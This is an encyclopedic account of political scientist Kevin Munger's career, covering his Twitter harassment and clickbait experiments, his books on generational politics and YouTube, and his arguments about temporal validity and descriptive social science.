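# Kevin Munger: Career and Work from New York University to the European University Institute

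## Training and posts, from New York to Florence

Kevin Munger is a political scientist who studies how the internet changes political communication and how social science can keep up with it. Since 2024 he has held the Chair of Computational Social Science at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence. He first drew wide attention with an experiment on racist harassment on Twitter. He has since written the books *Generation Gap* and *The YouTube Apparatus* and co-founded a journal for descriptive research on digital media. He also writes the newsletter Never Met a Science.

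Computational social science is the study of society with large digital datasets, text analysis and online experiments. Some of Munger's experiments are field experiments, in which the researcher randomly assigns people to different treatments in a setting where they already spend time, often without their knowing they are in a study. Others are survey experiments, in which respondents randomly receive different versions of a question or text, so that differences in their answers can be attributed to the version. His newsletter also discusses large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

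### New York University and the SMaPP lab

Munger graduated from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2012 with degrees in mathematics and economics, the latter with honors. He then studied politics at New York University (NYU), where he received an MA in 2015 and a PhD in 2018. The earliest publication on his CV is *Choosing in Groups*, a book he wrote with Michael Munger before his internet research. Cambridge University Press published it in 2014, but the usual count of his books as two excludes it.

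NYU was a good place to become interested in Twitter. Joshua Tucker, a professor in the department who had mainly studied elections and public opinion in post-communist countries, co-founded the Social Media and Political Participation (SMaPP) lab there in 2012 and co-directed it. Tucker's CV lists a National Science Foundation grant of just under $1 million in the lab's first year, for research on social media use and political participation, and about $15 million more between 2017 and 2020 from the same foundation and seven philanthropies. Part of that money paid for a larger successor, the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), which Tucker has co-directed with Jonathan Nagler since 2019.

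Tucker's papers of those years used datasets of a size few political scientists had worked with. One article on protest used data from 130 million Twitter users, and another linked people's survey answers to their Twitter accounts. Munger did similar work with Tucker and Nagler. In one paper they used social media to measure how a regime responds to protest, and in another they studied how accurate people's survey answers about social media are. For his first experiment, though, Munger collected the tweets himself, using streamR, software by Pablo Barberá, whom Tucker also advised.

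Munger's place in the lab is harder to label. Tucker's CV lists him under 2018 among the graduate students Tucker advised, but does not mark Tucker as the chair of Munger's committee. The CSMaP page *Kevin Munger* lists seven of his articles as related research, and Munger thanked the lab's members for comments on both of his Twitter experiments. So he was an advisee and a regular co-author, but none of these sources describes him as a member.

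### Rebuking racists on Twitter

Most earlier experiments on reducing prejudice had used convenience samples, often undergraduates, and had recorded what people said about their attitudes soon afterwards. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2016, in print 2017), Munger set out to measure behavior over two months.

To find subjects, Munger searched Twitter in August and September 2015 for users who had aimed a particular anti-black slur at somebody else. A program checked each user's recent tweets for a short list of offensive words, and he kept only users who had such a word in at least 3 percent of their tweets. In a random sample of 450 accounts, the most offensive quarter met that threshold. He then read the profiles himself and excluded anyone who was visibly not a white man, anyone who seemed to be a minor, and friends who appeared to be trading slurs as a joke. He kept anonymous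 accounts because so much of the harassment came from them. This left 242 subjects.

Within a day of the slur, an account that Munger controlled replied with a message that began "Hey man" and reminded the sender that such language hurts real people. The wording was always the same, but the accounts appeared to belong to different people. Each had the same cartoon face, with either light or dark skin, and a name to match. Each also had either ten followers at most or between 500 and 550, which Munger had bought. The four combinations of race and follower count were the treatments, and a control group received no reply. Each of the five groups had between 44 and 51 subjects.

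Only the rebuke from a white account with many followers had a clear effect. In the week after it, subjects reduced their use of the slur by 0.26 times a day more than the control group did. The difference fell to 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months Munger could no longer distinguish it from zero. He estimated that the rebuke led to about 186 fewer uses of the word in a month among 50 subjects. The other three treatments also had negative estimated effects, but these were not statistically significant.

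The reduction in use of the slur appeared only among the 158 subjects who showed neither a real name nor a picture of themselves. Among the other 84, no treatment reduced it, and a rebuke from a black account with few followers made them use it more. This contradicted one of the predictions Munger had registered before collecting any data, that anonymous users would care less about a stranger's disapproval. One theory in social psychology does predict something like this result, because it holds that people who shed their personal identity online rely more on their group identity and so respond more to what they take to be the group's norms. But the subjects had chosen their own level of anonymity, and Munger warned that the difference might come from some other trait associated with that choice.

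The evidence for the main result is limited. The groups were small, and the analysis compares each treatment with the control group. A claim about the sender's race or following requires evidence that the four treatments differed from one another, and a significant effect in only one of them does not establish that. The result also depends on the anonymous subjects. If an account shows no name or face, it is hard to be sure that a white man runs it and that the white account therefore belonged to his own group.

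Missing data are less of a worry. Some subjects deleted their accounts, made them private or were banned, and Munger counted them as having stopped using the slur. When he instead assumed that they had carried on as before, the estimates shrank only slightly. The outcome measure is narrow, since it counts uses of one word on one platform, and Munger left open whether the rebukes changed anyone's attitudes or offline conduct.

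The subjects had not consented to take part, and Munger never told them about the study. NYU's review board approved this. He argued that a scolding from a stranger falls within the normal experience of using Twitter, and that a debriefing would have given his personal details to people with a record of harassment. The article won a prize from the elections and public opinion section of the American Political Science Association for the best paper in *Political Behavior* that year, and *The New Yorker* and *The Atlantic* covered it.

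He repeated the method during the 2016 presidential campaign on partisans who were abusing each other in arguments about politicians. In *Don't @ Me* (2020), he reports that rebukes with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than rebukes without one over the first week, though no effect appeared on the first day. He also reports that Republicans and Democrats did not respond to the different kinds of moral appeal as he had expected.

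### A null result on clickbait

Munger's other main line of work from this period concerned headlines. Clickbait originally withheld information to make readers curious. Upworthy, a publisher, used such headlines to reach more than 80 million visitors a month in under two years. Then Facebook began to measure how quickly readers came back from a story and demoted stories that seemed to disappoint them. Upworthy's audience fell to 20 million within a year. Publishers still had to compete for clicks on each story, and Munger and his co-authors argued that many had turned to what they called partisan emotional clickbait, headlines that appeal openly to the feelings of one party's supporters.

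Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020) tested three hypotheses about clickbait in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*. They expected it to increase affective polarization (the dislike and distrust between Republicans and Democrats) and to lower trust in online media. They also expected readers to remember more of the story, because emotional arousal can sharpen attention.

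The March 2019 manuscript of *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* describes a survey experiment that the team ran on two groups of people. One came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where many social scientists recruit subjects. Its workers tend to be young and at ease online, which makes them poor subjects for a study of who falls for clickbait. So the team also bought an eye-catching advertisement on Facebook and surveyed the people who clicked on it. Their mean age was 49, compared with 37 for the Mechanical Turk group, and three quarters of them were women.

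Respondents first saw sets of four headlines and picked the story they most wanted to read from each, which measured their taste for clickbait. They then read one news story. It was the same CNN Money report on jobs figures for everyone except a placebo group, which read about sports. Some saw the report under the headline "Trump economic policies working", and others under "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" Two more versions had headlines with the opposite slant, aimed at Democrats. Afterwards respondents rated both parties from 0 to 100, said how much they trusted the media, and answered factual questions about the story.

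Among the 1,608 people from Mechanical Turk and 1,303 from Facebook who gave usable data, the clickbait versions made no detectable difference to any of the three outcomes. There is some evidence that the survey could have detected an effect. People who read the jobs story generally answered questions about it better than the placebo group, so they were paying attention. On Mechanical Turk, the pro-Trump headlines, with or without clickbait, made Republicans warmer toward their party and independents cooler, as a large literature on party cues would predict. The team found this only in a later, unplanned analysis, and it did not recur in the Facebook group.

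The Facebook half of the study is weaker than its size suggests. When asked to click through to the story, 31 percent of the Facebook group dropped out, compared with 6 percent on Mechanical Turk. Those who left may well have included people with little digital skill, the group of most interest. The treatment was also slight, since participants read a single headline once, above an unchanged and rather dry article. This is weak evidence that years of such headlines have no effect. Munger offered a similar reading in CSMaP's *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?* (2020), saying that people who follow the news have already seen plenty of these headlines and are unlikely to find another one compelling in a survey.

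The study's descriptive findings hold up better. In both groups, older people chose clickbait more often and Democrats chose it less often, but these differences were small compared with the preference for headlines that favored one's own party. Overall, respondents picked the clickbait version slightly less than half the time. The team did not conclude that clickbait fails to attract readers, since publishers had tested it on a far larger scale and the survey headlines lacked the picture and source that accompany them on Facebook. They concluded instead that clickbait may matter mostly through its effect on what different people read.

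One remark in the 2019 manuscript anticipates Munger's later work on method. To show that partisan clickbait was common, the team had to cite reports by Buzzsumo, a company that tracks online content, because no academic research on it existed. They added that there might never be any, since knowledge about online media goes out of date faster than journals can publish it.

Munger also worked with two specialists in political text analysis on measuring how difficult political texts are to read. In *Measuring and Explaining Political Sophistication through Textual Complexity*, Benoit, Munger and Spirling (2019) objected that the usual readability scores come from tests on schoolchildren in the 1940s. They asked online workers to make thousands of judgments about which of two short political passages was easier, and fitted a model to the answers that also accounts for how rare each word was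 when the text was written.

### Princeton and Penn State

Munger left NYU in 2018 for a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton's Center for the Study of Democratic Politics. In 2019 he became assistant professor of political science and social data analytics at Pennsylvania State University, where he stayed until 2024. As a graduate student he had been a teaching assistant for Arthur Spirling's course on text as data, and at Penn State he taught an undergraduate course of the same name four times. He also taught doctoral seminars on media and politics and, in 2023, on causal inference.

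Munger's CV lists 34 peer-reviewed items, including his books, and 27 of them are dated from 2019 to 2024. Facebook, whose platform he studied, gave him $100,000 in 2020 under a program for research on misinformation and polarization. He was also one of four principal investigators on a $969,287 grant from the National Science Foundation in 2023.

In 2022 Penn State gave him an early-career professorship named for Jeffrey and Sharon Hyde and for the political science program's Board of Visitors. He kept it through 2023–24, which he spent as a visiting research scholar at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. His profile there, *Kevin Munger*, describes his specialty as the economics of online media and mentions digital experiments on clickbait, so he was still working on questions from his NYU years.

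### The chair in Florence

Munger gave a talk to the Department of Political and Social Sciences at the European University Institute (EUI) in December 2023 and joined the department in 2024. His rank is assistant professor, though the word "chair" may suggest a senior professorship. The EUI's profile, *Kevin Munger*, lists him as full-time in that rank, and his member page at the research network EGAP, also titled *Kevin Munger*, lists the same post. Neither page gives an end date.

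Under its founding Convention, the European University Institute is to develop research programs on "the major issues confronting contemporary European society", as quoted in the institute's notice for the *Stein Rokkan Chair in Comparative Politics*. Munger teaches there at doctoral level. His CV lists a 2025 PhD seminar on media, social media and politics, a subject he had also taught at Penn State. In an interview published by CIVICA, an alliance of ten European social science institutions, after he visited the Hertie School in Berlin, he said that he tries to teach students careful causal inference and transparent workflows, and to give them practice working with text, networks and the traces people leave online.

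His grants in Florence have so far been small compared with his American ones. The EUI's research council gave him €11,500 in 2024, and in 2025 he received a €12,000 CIVICA grant, which he shares with one other investigator. His research interests have also spread beyond experiments. His EUI profile lists TikTok, the streaming site Twitch, the philosophy of social science, and American Pragmatism, which he applies to the theory and practice of digital democracy.

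## Two books: Generation Gap and The YouTube Apparatus

### From a browser tab to digital literacy

In a 2022 podcast interview with Matt Grossmann, *Why the Baby Boomers Rule American Politics*, Munger said that two observations led him to study generations. Research on the 2016 election repeatedly found that older people saw and shared more misinformation than younger people did. Then, in his own surveys on clickbait, he asked respondents to open a new browser tab, look something up and return, and many of the older ones never did.

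He wanted to know why, and began to study digital literacy with the political scientist Andrew Guess. They defined it as the ability to judge what one finds online and the basic skills needed to do so. To measure these skills, they surveyed very different groups, including 503 workers from Mechanical Turk, 451 people who had clicked on a Facebook advertisement, 18 people taking beginners' computer classes at public libraries, and a national sample of 2,146. One exercise was to find the name of Croatia's prime minister. They also asked people how well they knew terms such as "phishing" and "hashtag". On this second measure, scored from 1 to 5, only about 1 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers scored below 2.5, compared with 6 percent of the national sample and 17 percent of the library group.

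Older people knew fewer of the terms in the national and Facebook samples, but age made no difference among the Mechanical Turk workers. Munger and Guess attributed this to the site being awkward to use, which means a 70-year-old who manages to work there is probably unusually skilled for that age. A researcher who recruits only on Mechanical Turk could therefore wrongly conclude that age has nothing to do with skill. Munger recommended recruiting through Facebook advertisements instead, though he cautioned that research on older adults can raise its own ethical problems.

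Munger and Guess suspected that low digital literacy explained much of the link between age and sharing false news. Later evidence counts against this. Researchers who matched the survey answers of nearly 10,000 Americans to records of their online behavior confirmed that older people engaged more with dubious news, but found that they were no worse at telling reliable stories from dubious ones. Some older people may share dubious stories because they are strong partisans, regardless of their digital skills.

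### The argument for Boomer ballast

By then Munger had decided the subject was too large for a paper. In *Generation Gap* (2022), he argues that conflict between generations will define American politics and culture in the 2020s. His central idea is "Boomer ballast", the Baby Boomers' disproportionate hold on population, wealth, housing, political power and the media, which slows change. He borrows part of the reasoning from Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century founder of positivism, who thought longer lives would slow progress because the old would restrain the young for longer.

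In Penn State News' *Q&A* (2023), Munger gives about 76 million US births for the Boomers (1946–64), 55 million for Generation X (1965–80) and 62 million for the Millennials (1981–96). The Boomer label covers 19 years and the Millennial label only 16, so births per year were nearly equal, at 4 million and 3.9 million. Generation X was smaller, at 3.4 million a year. The size of the Boomer generation therefore cannot explain much of its advantage over Millennials, and Munger's case depends on what happened to the Boomers later.

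Baby Boomers reached adulthood during a long period of growth, when houses were affordable and universities were hiring. Their numbers brought early political gains. Munger cites the constitutional amendment that lowered the voting age to 18, which let many of them start voting three years sooner. Those who bought homes young had decades to build wealth, and by 2023 Boomers held half of the nation's wealth, more than Generation X and Millennials combined. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government supported the mortgage market, which helped existing owners, who were disproportionately Boomers. The low interest rates that followed gave these owners a reason to stay in their homes, which left fewer houses for younger buyers. Munger reads the rescue as a sign of the generation's political power, but the fact that Boomers benefited does not prove that their influence led officials to choose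 it.

The evidence from Congress is more direct. Boomers already held a tenth of the seats in the House of Representatives when their median age was 25, the minimum age for members. In Roll Call's *Boomers are in charge, and they still haven't peaked* (2022), Munger pointed out that Millennials had not yet reached a tenth, although their median age was 32. Boomers also held the presidency for 28 years, from Bill Clinton's inauguration in 1993 until Joe Biden, who was born in 1942, took office in 2021.

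Older people also vote more. An early summary of *Generation Gap*, then titled *The Silver Vote*, projects that people over 60 will be a third of American adults by 2030 and probably more than 40 percent of voters. Munger says the two-party system leaves young people few ways around this. In much of Europe, a green party with a tenth of the vote can win a tenth of the seats, and its young members then learn to organize and run for office. Young Americans must join one of two parties that Boomers already run.

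Social Security, the federal pension program, is Munger's main example of the consequences for policy. Congress has known for decades that the program would owe more than it collected, and a modest tax increase while the Boomers were working would have made them pay for more of their own benefits. Congress kept putting off the increase, and will eventually have to cut pensions or tax younger workers more. Munger expects it to side with the retirees.

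He does not think the argument applies well to other countries. It depends on an American combination of birth rates, prosperity and party rules, and he told Grossmann that he would not expect it to hold in Germany, for example.

### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a survey in 2022 finds that 70-year-olds vote more often than 30-year-olds. People may vote more as they get older, which is an age effect. Or people born in 1952 may always have voted more than people born in 1992, which is a cohort effect. A researcher could wait until 2062 and interview the younger group again at 70. The cohort would be the same, but something in the intervening forty years might have changed how often everybody votes, which is a period effect.

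Waiting does not help because birth year equals current year minus age, so any two of the three determine the third. If each year of age added one point on a scale of conservatism and nothing else mattered, a 70-year-old in 2022 would score 70 and a 30-year-old would score 30. They would get the same scores if age had no effect, but each calendar year added one point for everyone and each later year of birth subtracted one. The 70-year-old would score 2022 − 1952 = 70, and the 30-year-old would score 2022 − 1992 = 30. The two accounts give the same score for every person in every year, although people grow more conservative with age only in the first.

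The general form is short. Let

score = *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year.

If a researcher adds any number *k* to *a* and to *c* and subtracts it from *p*, the score changes by *k* × (age − year + birth year), which is always zero. Infinitely many combinations of the three effects therefore fit the data equally well, and the researcher must use an assumption from outside the data to choose among them. This problem affects only steady trends, so the researcher can still detect a group of birth years that departs from the trend on either side of it.

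Munger mostly sets the problem aside. He told Grossmann that many causes, some of them unrelated, had produced Boomer ballast, and that he could not say how much each contributed. He was more interested in its effects. This approach is reasonable for much of the book, since counting homeowners or senators by generation doesn't require separating age from cohort. It is less satisfactory when he predicts what younger generations will want from government, because that depends on whether their views will change as they age.

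He makes an exception for Congress, where the records go back more than two centuries and he can compare generations at the same age. This removes the effect of age but does not separate the effects of cohort and period. The people who stand out in his analysis were born between about 1940 and 1950. The early summary shows a similar pattern among presidential nominees. From 2000 to 2016, every major-party nominee except John McCain and Barack Obama was born between 1943 and 1948. Both groups include people born before and after the baby boom began in 1946, so the best evidence that birth year matters in American politics does not fit the Boomer label very well.

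Munger concedes the general point. He cites work by the statistician Andrew Gelman, who found that a president's popularity while people are coming of age has a lasting effect on their party loyalty, and that the resulting groups of birth years do not match the popular generations. Munger defends the popular labels on the grounds that advertisers and the media repeated them until people adopted them as identities.

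### Generations as political groups

Surveys can measure whether people have adopted the generational labels. According to Munger, Boomers accept their label more readily than Millennials accept theirs, and members of Generation X are the least attached of all. He told Grossmann that Generation Z, born from the mid-1990s to about 2010, identified most strongly with its label, but that this is hard to interpret because its members are young. In the book, he reports that identification has risen in every generation, with the largest increase among the young.

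He developed this work with the political scientist Eric Plutzer in *Generations in Contemporary US Politics* (2023). They asked whether generations are only convenient statistical categories or have begun to act as political groups. Majorities of Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z accepted their label and said it mattered in their everyday lives. The younger generations in particular felt linked fate, the sense that what happens to one's group will affect one's own life. Each generation also had distinct priorities. When Munger and Plutzer described politicians who would put the interests of the young or the old first, respondents divided strongly by generation.

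Munger was more cautious when Grossmann pressed him on a similar survey experiment in the book. He said the effects were statistically significant but "not huge", and he doubted that many people enter a voting booth looking for the Millennial candidate. He also did not rank generation among the three most important political identities. The clearest hostility came from younger respondents, who opposed politicians promising to put older people's concerns first. Young and old voters have differed more in real elections, such as the 2020 Democratic primaries, but the candidates they chose there also differed in ideology, so the gap does not show that voters were thinking about generations.

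### Reviews and a forecast

In *We're All Boomers Now* (2023), The American Conservative's reviewer praised the book as analysis rather than another attack on Boomers, and called its forecast "increasingly close to vindication". The reviewer disagreed with Munger's expectation that the culture wars will fade along with the Boomers, arguing that the 1960s broke a social consensus that no change of generation will restore.

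In a review for the Independent Institute, the economist Randall Holcombe called the book excellent scholarship but rejected its conclusion. He argued that the issues Munger assigns to the young, such as climate change, student debt and inequality, were already Democratic issues, so the conflict looked to him more like one between parties than between generations. He also cited Munger's own report that people who changed how they described their ideology were more than twice as likely to move from liberal to conservative as the reverse. If so, Millennials may come to resemble the Boomers they replace. The age-period-cohort problem therefore directly affects the book's forecast.

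Andolina (2024), in *Youth, Generations, and Generational Research*, instead criticized Munger for saying too little about youth protest and for leaving out most of Generation X, an omission that turned out to matter.

Munger forecast that Boomer power would peak "sometime in the late 2020s" at the earliest. He told Grossmann in 2022 that the generation's hold on mainstream political institutions would keep growing for five years, and perhaps ten. The presidency has fitted the forecast so far. Both major-party nominees in 2024 were Boomers by the usual dates. Donald Trump, who was born in the first year of the boom, defeated Kamala Harris, who was born in the last, and returned to office in January 2025.

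Congress fits Munger's prediction less well. In 2023 Penn State News quoted him as saying that the Senate was the oldest in history and the House the second oldest, after the previous one. The Pew Research Center put the median age then at 57.9 in the House and 65.3 in the Senate, and at 57.5 and 64.7 when the next Congress opened in January 2025. Boomers still held most of the Senate, but members of Generation X now outnumbered them in the House. On that measure, Boomer power peaked before the earliest date Munger gave.

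The electorate is harder to judge. Apart from immigrants, hardly anyone can join a generation after its last birth year, so the Boomers' share of potential voters shrinks as they die and younger people turn 18. Their influence at elections can keep growing only if they vote at higher rates, give more money or spend more time on politics. Munger expects retirement to have that effect, and he could still be right, since the youngest Boomers do not turn 65 until 2029. That date also makes the book's estimate that the number of living retirees will peak around 2026 look early.

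Boomer power has no single measure. It can fall in the House of Representatives while it grows in the housing market, and Munger does not say how to weigh one against the other.

### Supply and demand on YouTube

While working on generations, Munger also studied YouTube, which political scientists had largely ignored. In the article *Right-Wing YouTube*, which first appeared online in 2020, Munger and Phillips (2022) found that three leading political science journals had published fifteen articles based mainly on quantitative analysis of Twitter data and none based on YouTube data, although more Americans used YouTube.

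Outside the discipline, the main worry was that YouTube's recommendations radicalized people. On this view, the algorithm promotes extreme videos because they hold attention, and leads viewers from mainstream material to the far right one suggestion at a time. Journalists had told many individual stories like this, and there was also some large-scale evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues had found that many people who commented on "Alt-Right" videos had earlier commented on milder channels, and described this as consistent with a radicalization pipeline.

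Munger and Phillips replied that people could follow such a path without an algorithm leading them. They explain political media through supply and demand, meaning what creators can cheaply make and what audiences want, and treat recommendation as only one part of the process. On the supply side, one person with a camera can start a channel and earn money from it. On the demand side, some viewers hold views that television does not serve, and YouTube helps them find creators who do. YouTube also greatly increased the number of political communities with enough videos to fill all the time a person can spend watching news in a day. They thought the real danger lay in these communities, where creators and committed viewers reinforce each other's views.

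They then measured how supply and viewing had changed. Viewing of the extreme right had been falling since the middle of 2017, well before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote such material. Most of the recent growth came from mainstream conservatives who had joined the platform. These findings fit poorly with the idea that the algorithm steadily pushes people rightward, but they do not rule out that recommendations radicalized some viewers. Munger and Phillips acknowledged that they could not observe how the algorithm worked, so they could not fully separate what viewers wanted from what YouTube had shown them.

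In later research, one team followed a large set of users from 2016 to 2019 and found little evidence that recommendations were driving attention to far-right or "anti-woke" channels. The far-right audience was small and not growing, although each of its members was watching more. Other researchers used automated accounts that imitated viewers. The further these accounts followed the recommendations, the more often they reached extreme or conspiratorial channels, especially if they had started on the far right. The two findings are compatible because an automated account clicks on whatever it is programmed to, while most people ignore most of what YouTube suggests. The algorithm is therefore a poor explanation for the size of the far-right audience, but it may have influenced people who were already in it.

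### Creators and their audiences

In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) turns the account into a short book and shifts the emphasis from viewers to video creators. He asks how audiences affect producers, whereas researchers of the broadcast era mostly studied how producers affected audiences. He argues that "demand creates its own supply", reversing the old economists' maxim that supply creates its own demand.

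Audiences influence YouTubers through metrics. Newspaper journalists once knew little about who read which story, and even after online figures became available, reporters at *The New York Times* kept competing for the front page of the print edition. A YouTuber sees views, likes and comments on every video almost at once and cannot easily ignore them. Creators make more of what did well, which attracts more of the viewers who liked it. Those viewers then reward the next step in the same direction. Munger calls YouTubers the creations of their audiences, and he understands radicalization as a fast version of this loop, in which audiences and creators radicalize each other.

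If he is right, some channels should respond more than others. A channel that belongs to a television network has editors, a brand and other income, while an independent YouTuber depends on the loyalty of viewers who feel they know the person on screen. Munger sorted a large sample of political channels into these two types and found significant differences in audience measures between them across fifteen years of data. He deliberately confined himself to quantitative description, which measures what is happening without trying to establish a cause.

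That choice limits what the comparison can show. Independent channels may have different audiences because the channels adapt to them, or because different people start such channels. A Social Science Research Council article on YouTube politics classified 2,932 channels, 43 percent of them on the right and 32 percent on the left, and found a cluster of right-wing channels that were also independent and built around a personality. Differences between independent and affiliated channels could therefore also be partly ideological.

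*Generation Gap* applies the same idea on a larger scale. People watch far more media once they reach their sixties, and Boomers have money to spend as well as time. Producers who can measure this demand supply more of what Boomers already like. Munger's favorite example is Tom Cruise, who played the same character again in the sequel to *Top Gun*. Munger also found that the average age of working film stars rose sharply just as the first Boomers were retiring. The timing fits his explanation, though studios have other reasons to prefer a familiar name. Young people have little reason to wait for a place on cable news when they can start a channel and learn directly what other young people want to watch. By catering to Boomers, older media therefore also help Generation Z to grow up on videos made by its peers.

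For a Social Data Research Fellowship he received in 2020, Munger proposed a direct test of whether individual creators change in response to their viewers. He would compare the transcripts of a channel's videos with the comments on its earlier ones, to see whether the comments predicted what the creator said next. He thought the answer mattered for policy. If committed ideologues supply most of the extreme material, YouTube should demote or ban them. If it comes from people seeking an audience for profit, YouTube could stop paying for the individual videos, and those creators would have no reason to make more.

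## Temporal validity and the journal he co-founded

Platforms like YouTube keep changing their algorithms, which makes experiments on them hard to repeat. In 2020, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The following summer, Instagram responded to competition from TikTok by making its feed far more algorithmic. The results came out in 2023. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger called the study "already historical". Nobody could repeat it either, because Instagram had changed too much since 2020.

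Random assignment still gives a trustworthy estimate of how the change affected those users at that time. Munger asks how much people can learn from that estimate about Instagram at a later time. He uses the term "temporal validity" for the degree to which a finding made at one time holds later.

### Why sound experiments go out of date

Munger stated his claim in the title of a 2019 essay, *The Limited Value of Non-Replicable Field Experiments in Contexts with Low Temporal Validity*. He worked through the reasoning in another paper that year, *Knowledge Decays*.

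He starts from the fact that an experiment measures an effect on particular people, in one place, at one time. To predict the effect somewhere else, researchers can estimate it separately for different groups and then adjust for how common each group is in the new setting:

effect in new setting = sum over all groups of (effect on group × group's share of new setting)

Suppose a warning label reduces the sharing of false stories by 10 percentage points among users under 40 and by 4 points among older users. In a town where a quarter of users are under 40, the predicted reduction is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 points.

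The prediction requires the label to be the same in both towns. Any difference in how the towns respond must come from characteristics the researchers have measured, here only age. The original study must also have included every age group that lives in the second town, because otherwise the sum would lack an estimated effect for the missing group.

Munger argues that these assumptions eventually fail because the future contains things that the past did not. His example is censorship before the Arab Spring. Governments could once keep media coverage favorable by censoring it, but this stopped working when enough people had camera phones and internet access. Even with perfect data from the 1990s, a researcher could not have estimated how censorship works on people with smartphones.

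Munger accepts that prediction can work when a subject changes slowly. One team used census data from 166 combinations of country and year to study whether parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have another. With data from more than 50 of these combinations, the team could generally predict the effect in others without bias. But a strictly enforced two-child policy would reduce the effect to zero, and no one could predict that from the earlier data. Munger thinks other sources of error matter more than change over time for most social science questions. Online behavior is the exception, because findings about it may become outdated faster than academics can produce new ones.

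In his 2023 paper, *Temporal Validity as Meta-Science*, Munger reduced the problem to three statements: applying a finding requires knowledge of the setting where someone will apply it, that setting is in the future, and nobody has knowledge of the future. Taken strictly, this applies to every science, so the practical argument depends on how fast a subject changes. *Knowledge Decays* illustrates that speed with examples but does not measure it. The notation is also inconsistent. Munger defines the rate of change, *r*, as the time before a new variable appears, but then says that faster technological progress increases *r*. By his definition, it would decrease *r*.

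A later version of the idea avoids this difficulty. Mark Rubin quotes a 2026 paper in which Munger compares how long an experiment takes with how quickly the thing it studies changes. A three-year study may therefore be quick enough for one subject and far too slow for another.

Munger's ideal is for researchers to repeat studies often, on a panel of people that they keep up to date. Technology companies come close, with thousands of experiments on millions of users, but they keep the results to themselves. Universities cannot afford such frequent studies, so he thinks they need theory to carry findings into new settings, though he has little faith in the judgment of individual experts. He suggests regular surveys of political scientists, like those the University of Chicago's business school runs among economists, and formal methods for combining experts' expectations with evidence. He thinks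 the easiest change would be to give descriptive research more status.

### The reply from Jang and colleagues

Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, object that Munger holds researchers to an impossible standard. He had described randomized trials as "agnostic", meaning that they require no modeling assumptions about the world. But even a perfect trial requires some, such as that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, which is a strong assumption on a social network. Researchers who accept this can also accept reasonable assumptions about time. People expect a light switch to work tomorrow because they understand the mechanism and have no reason to think it will change. Jang and colleagues call such beliefs, which data can only partly verify, "gnosis".

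The two sides are closer on this point than they first appear. Munger told the authors privately that he had been describing the usual case for randomized trials, not his own view. In *Knowledge Decays* he had already endorsed the political scientist Tara Slough's argument that these trials always depend on a model of the world, whether or not the researcher states it.

Jang and colleagues also think that researchers can often explain why findings decay. They borrow from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that economic predictions fail partly because people learn and change their behavior. When health authorities published surgical death rates, hospitals had a reason to prefer healthier patients, and sicker patients seem to have fared worse as a result. Someone who had studied the hospitals' incentives might have predicted this. Online creators likewise adapt to the algorithm that ranks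 their work, so an experiment on a feed has to account for how they respond.

A finding can also be useful without producing an accurate prediction. The germ theory of disease, for example, amounts to advice to look for a microorganism, and it is valuable even though many diseases have other causes. Jang and colleagues therefore reject Munger's claim that rigorous causal research is too expensive where knowledge decays quickly. In their view, fast-changing systems are often the ones social scientists most want to understand.

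They concede that if guaranteed prediction were the only test of a research program, Munger's contradiction would be troubling. They also accept that some changes are unforeseeable. Lucas's approach, they acknowledge, requires researchers and the people they study to view future shocks in much the same way, which is "far from a modest condition". Munger concedes that social science has goals other than prediction. He also accepts that some old knowledge must carry over, and that researchers cannot avoid judging whether a new setting is similar enough to an old one.

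The remaining disagreement is largely about where to spend research money. Jang and colleagues give good examples of why findings decay, but none in which researchers successfully applied the result of a platform experiment to a changed platform. Munger would need measured rates of decay to show which subjects change too fast for experiments to be worth their cost.

He returned to the subject with Drew Dimmery, a data scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin. *Enough?* (Dimmery and Munger, 2025) responds to another paper Aronow co-wrote, on whether randomized trials are "enough" for reliable estimation when observational studies are not. It does not mention *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, but part of its argument bears on that paper. Researchers could in principle choose people and places at random, and so avoid assuming that they are typical, but they cannot choose the date at random.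 An experiment has no chance of happening before somebody thinks of it, and nobody can guarantee it a 5 percent chance of happening between 2200 and 2210. Some assumption about time is therefore unavoidable, which Jang and colleagues would accept.

Dimmery and Munger also acknowledge that experiments depend on strong assumptions, beginning with the decision to divide the world into treatment and control. They still value experiments because they create situations that did not exist before, so people can learn whether those situations would be an improvement.

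### The case for description

The formula for predicting an effect in a new setting has two parts, one of which is purely a description of who is in that setting and in what proportions. Munger argues that keeping such facts current takes fewer resources than keeping causal estimates current, especially when software can collect the facts automatically.

Such figures also cannot be collected afterwards. The Pew Research Center began asking Americans about social media before its political importance was obvious. When political scientists became interested, they needed Pew's figures because they could not go back and collect their own. By 2019, one Pew report from 2015, based on about 3,500 people, had been cited 1,700 times.

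Munger has gone further, saying that a descriptive science of media would have been far more useful for anticipating the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. This claim is hard to assess because no such science existed at the time. Description also doesn't show how each group would respond, which is the other part of the formula. Munger admits that researchers often discover which characteristics matter only after it is too late to record them.

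When Munger and his colleagues launched a journal for quantitative description, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky welcomed it but questioned, in *Is Quantitative Description without Causal Reasoning Possible?* (2021), whether description can do without causal reasoning. Munger's own research gives some reason to doubt that it can. He would have had little reason to sort YouTube channels into independent and affiliated ones without the causal idea that independence changes how creators behave.

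### Founding the journal

Munger called for a "Journal of Quantitative Description" in one of his first newsletter posts. He then founded it with Andrew Guess, his co-author on digital literacy, and Eszter Hargittai, a communication scholar and sociologist at the University of Zurich. In *Describing the Journal of Quantitative Description*, Munger presented it as a contribution to metascience, the study of how science is done. He wanted to increase the total useful knowledge, and thought this mattered as much as improving the statistics in any one paper.

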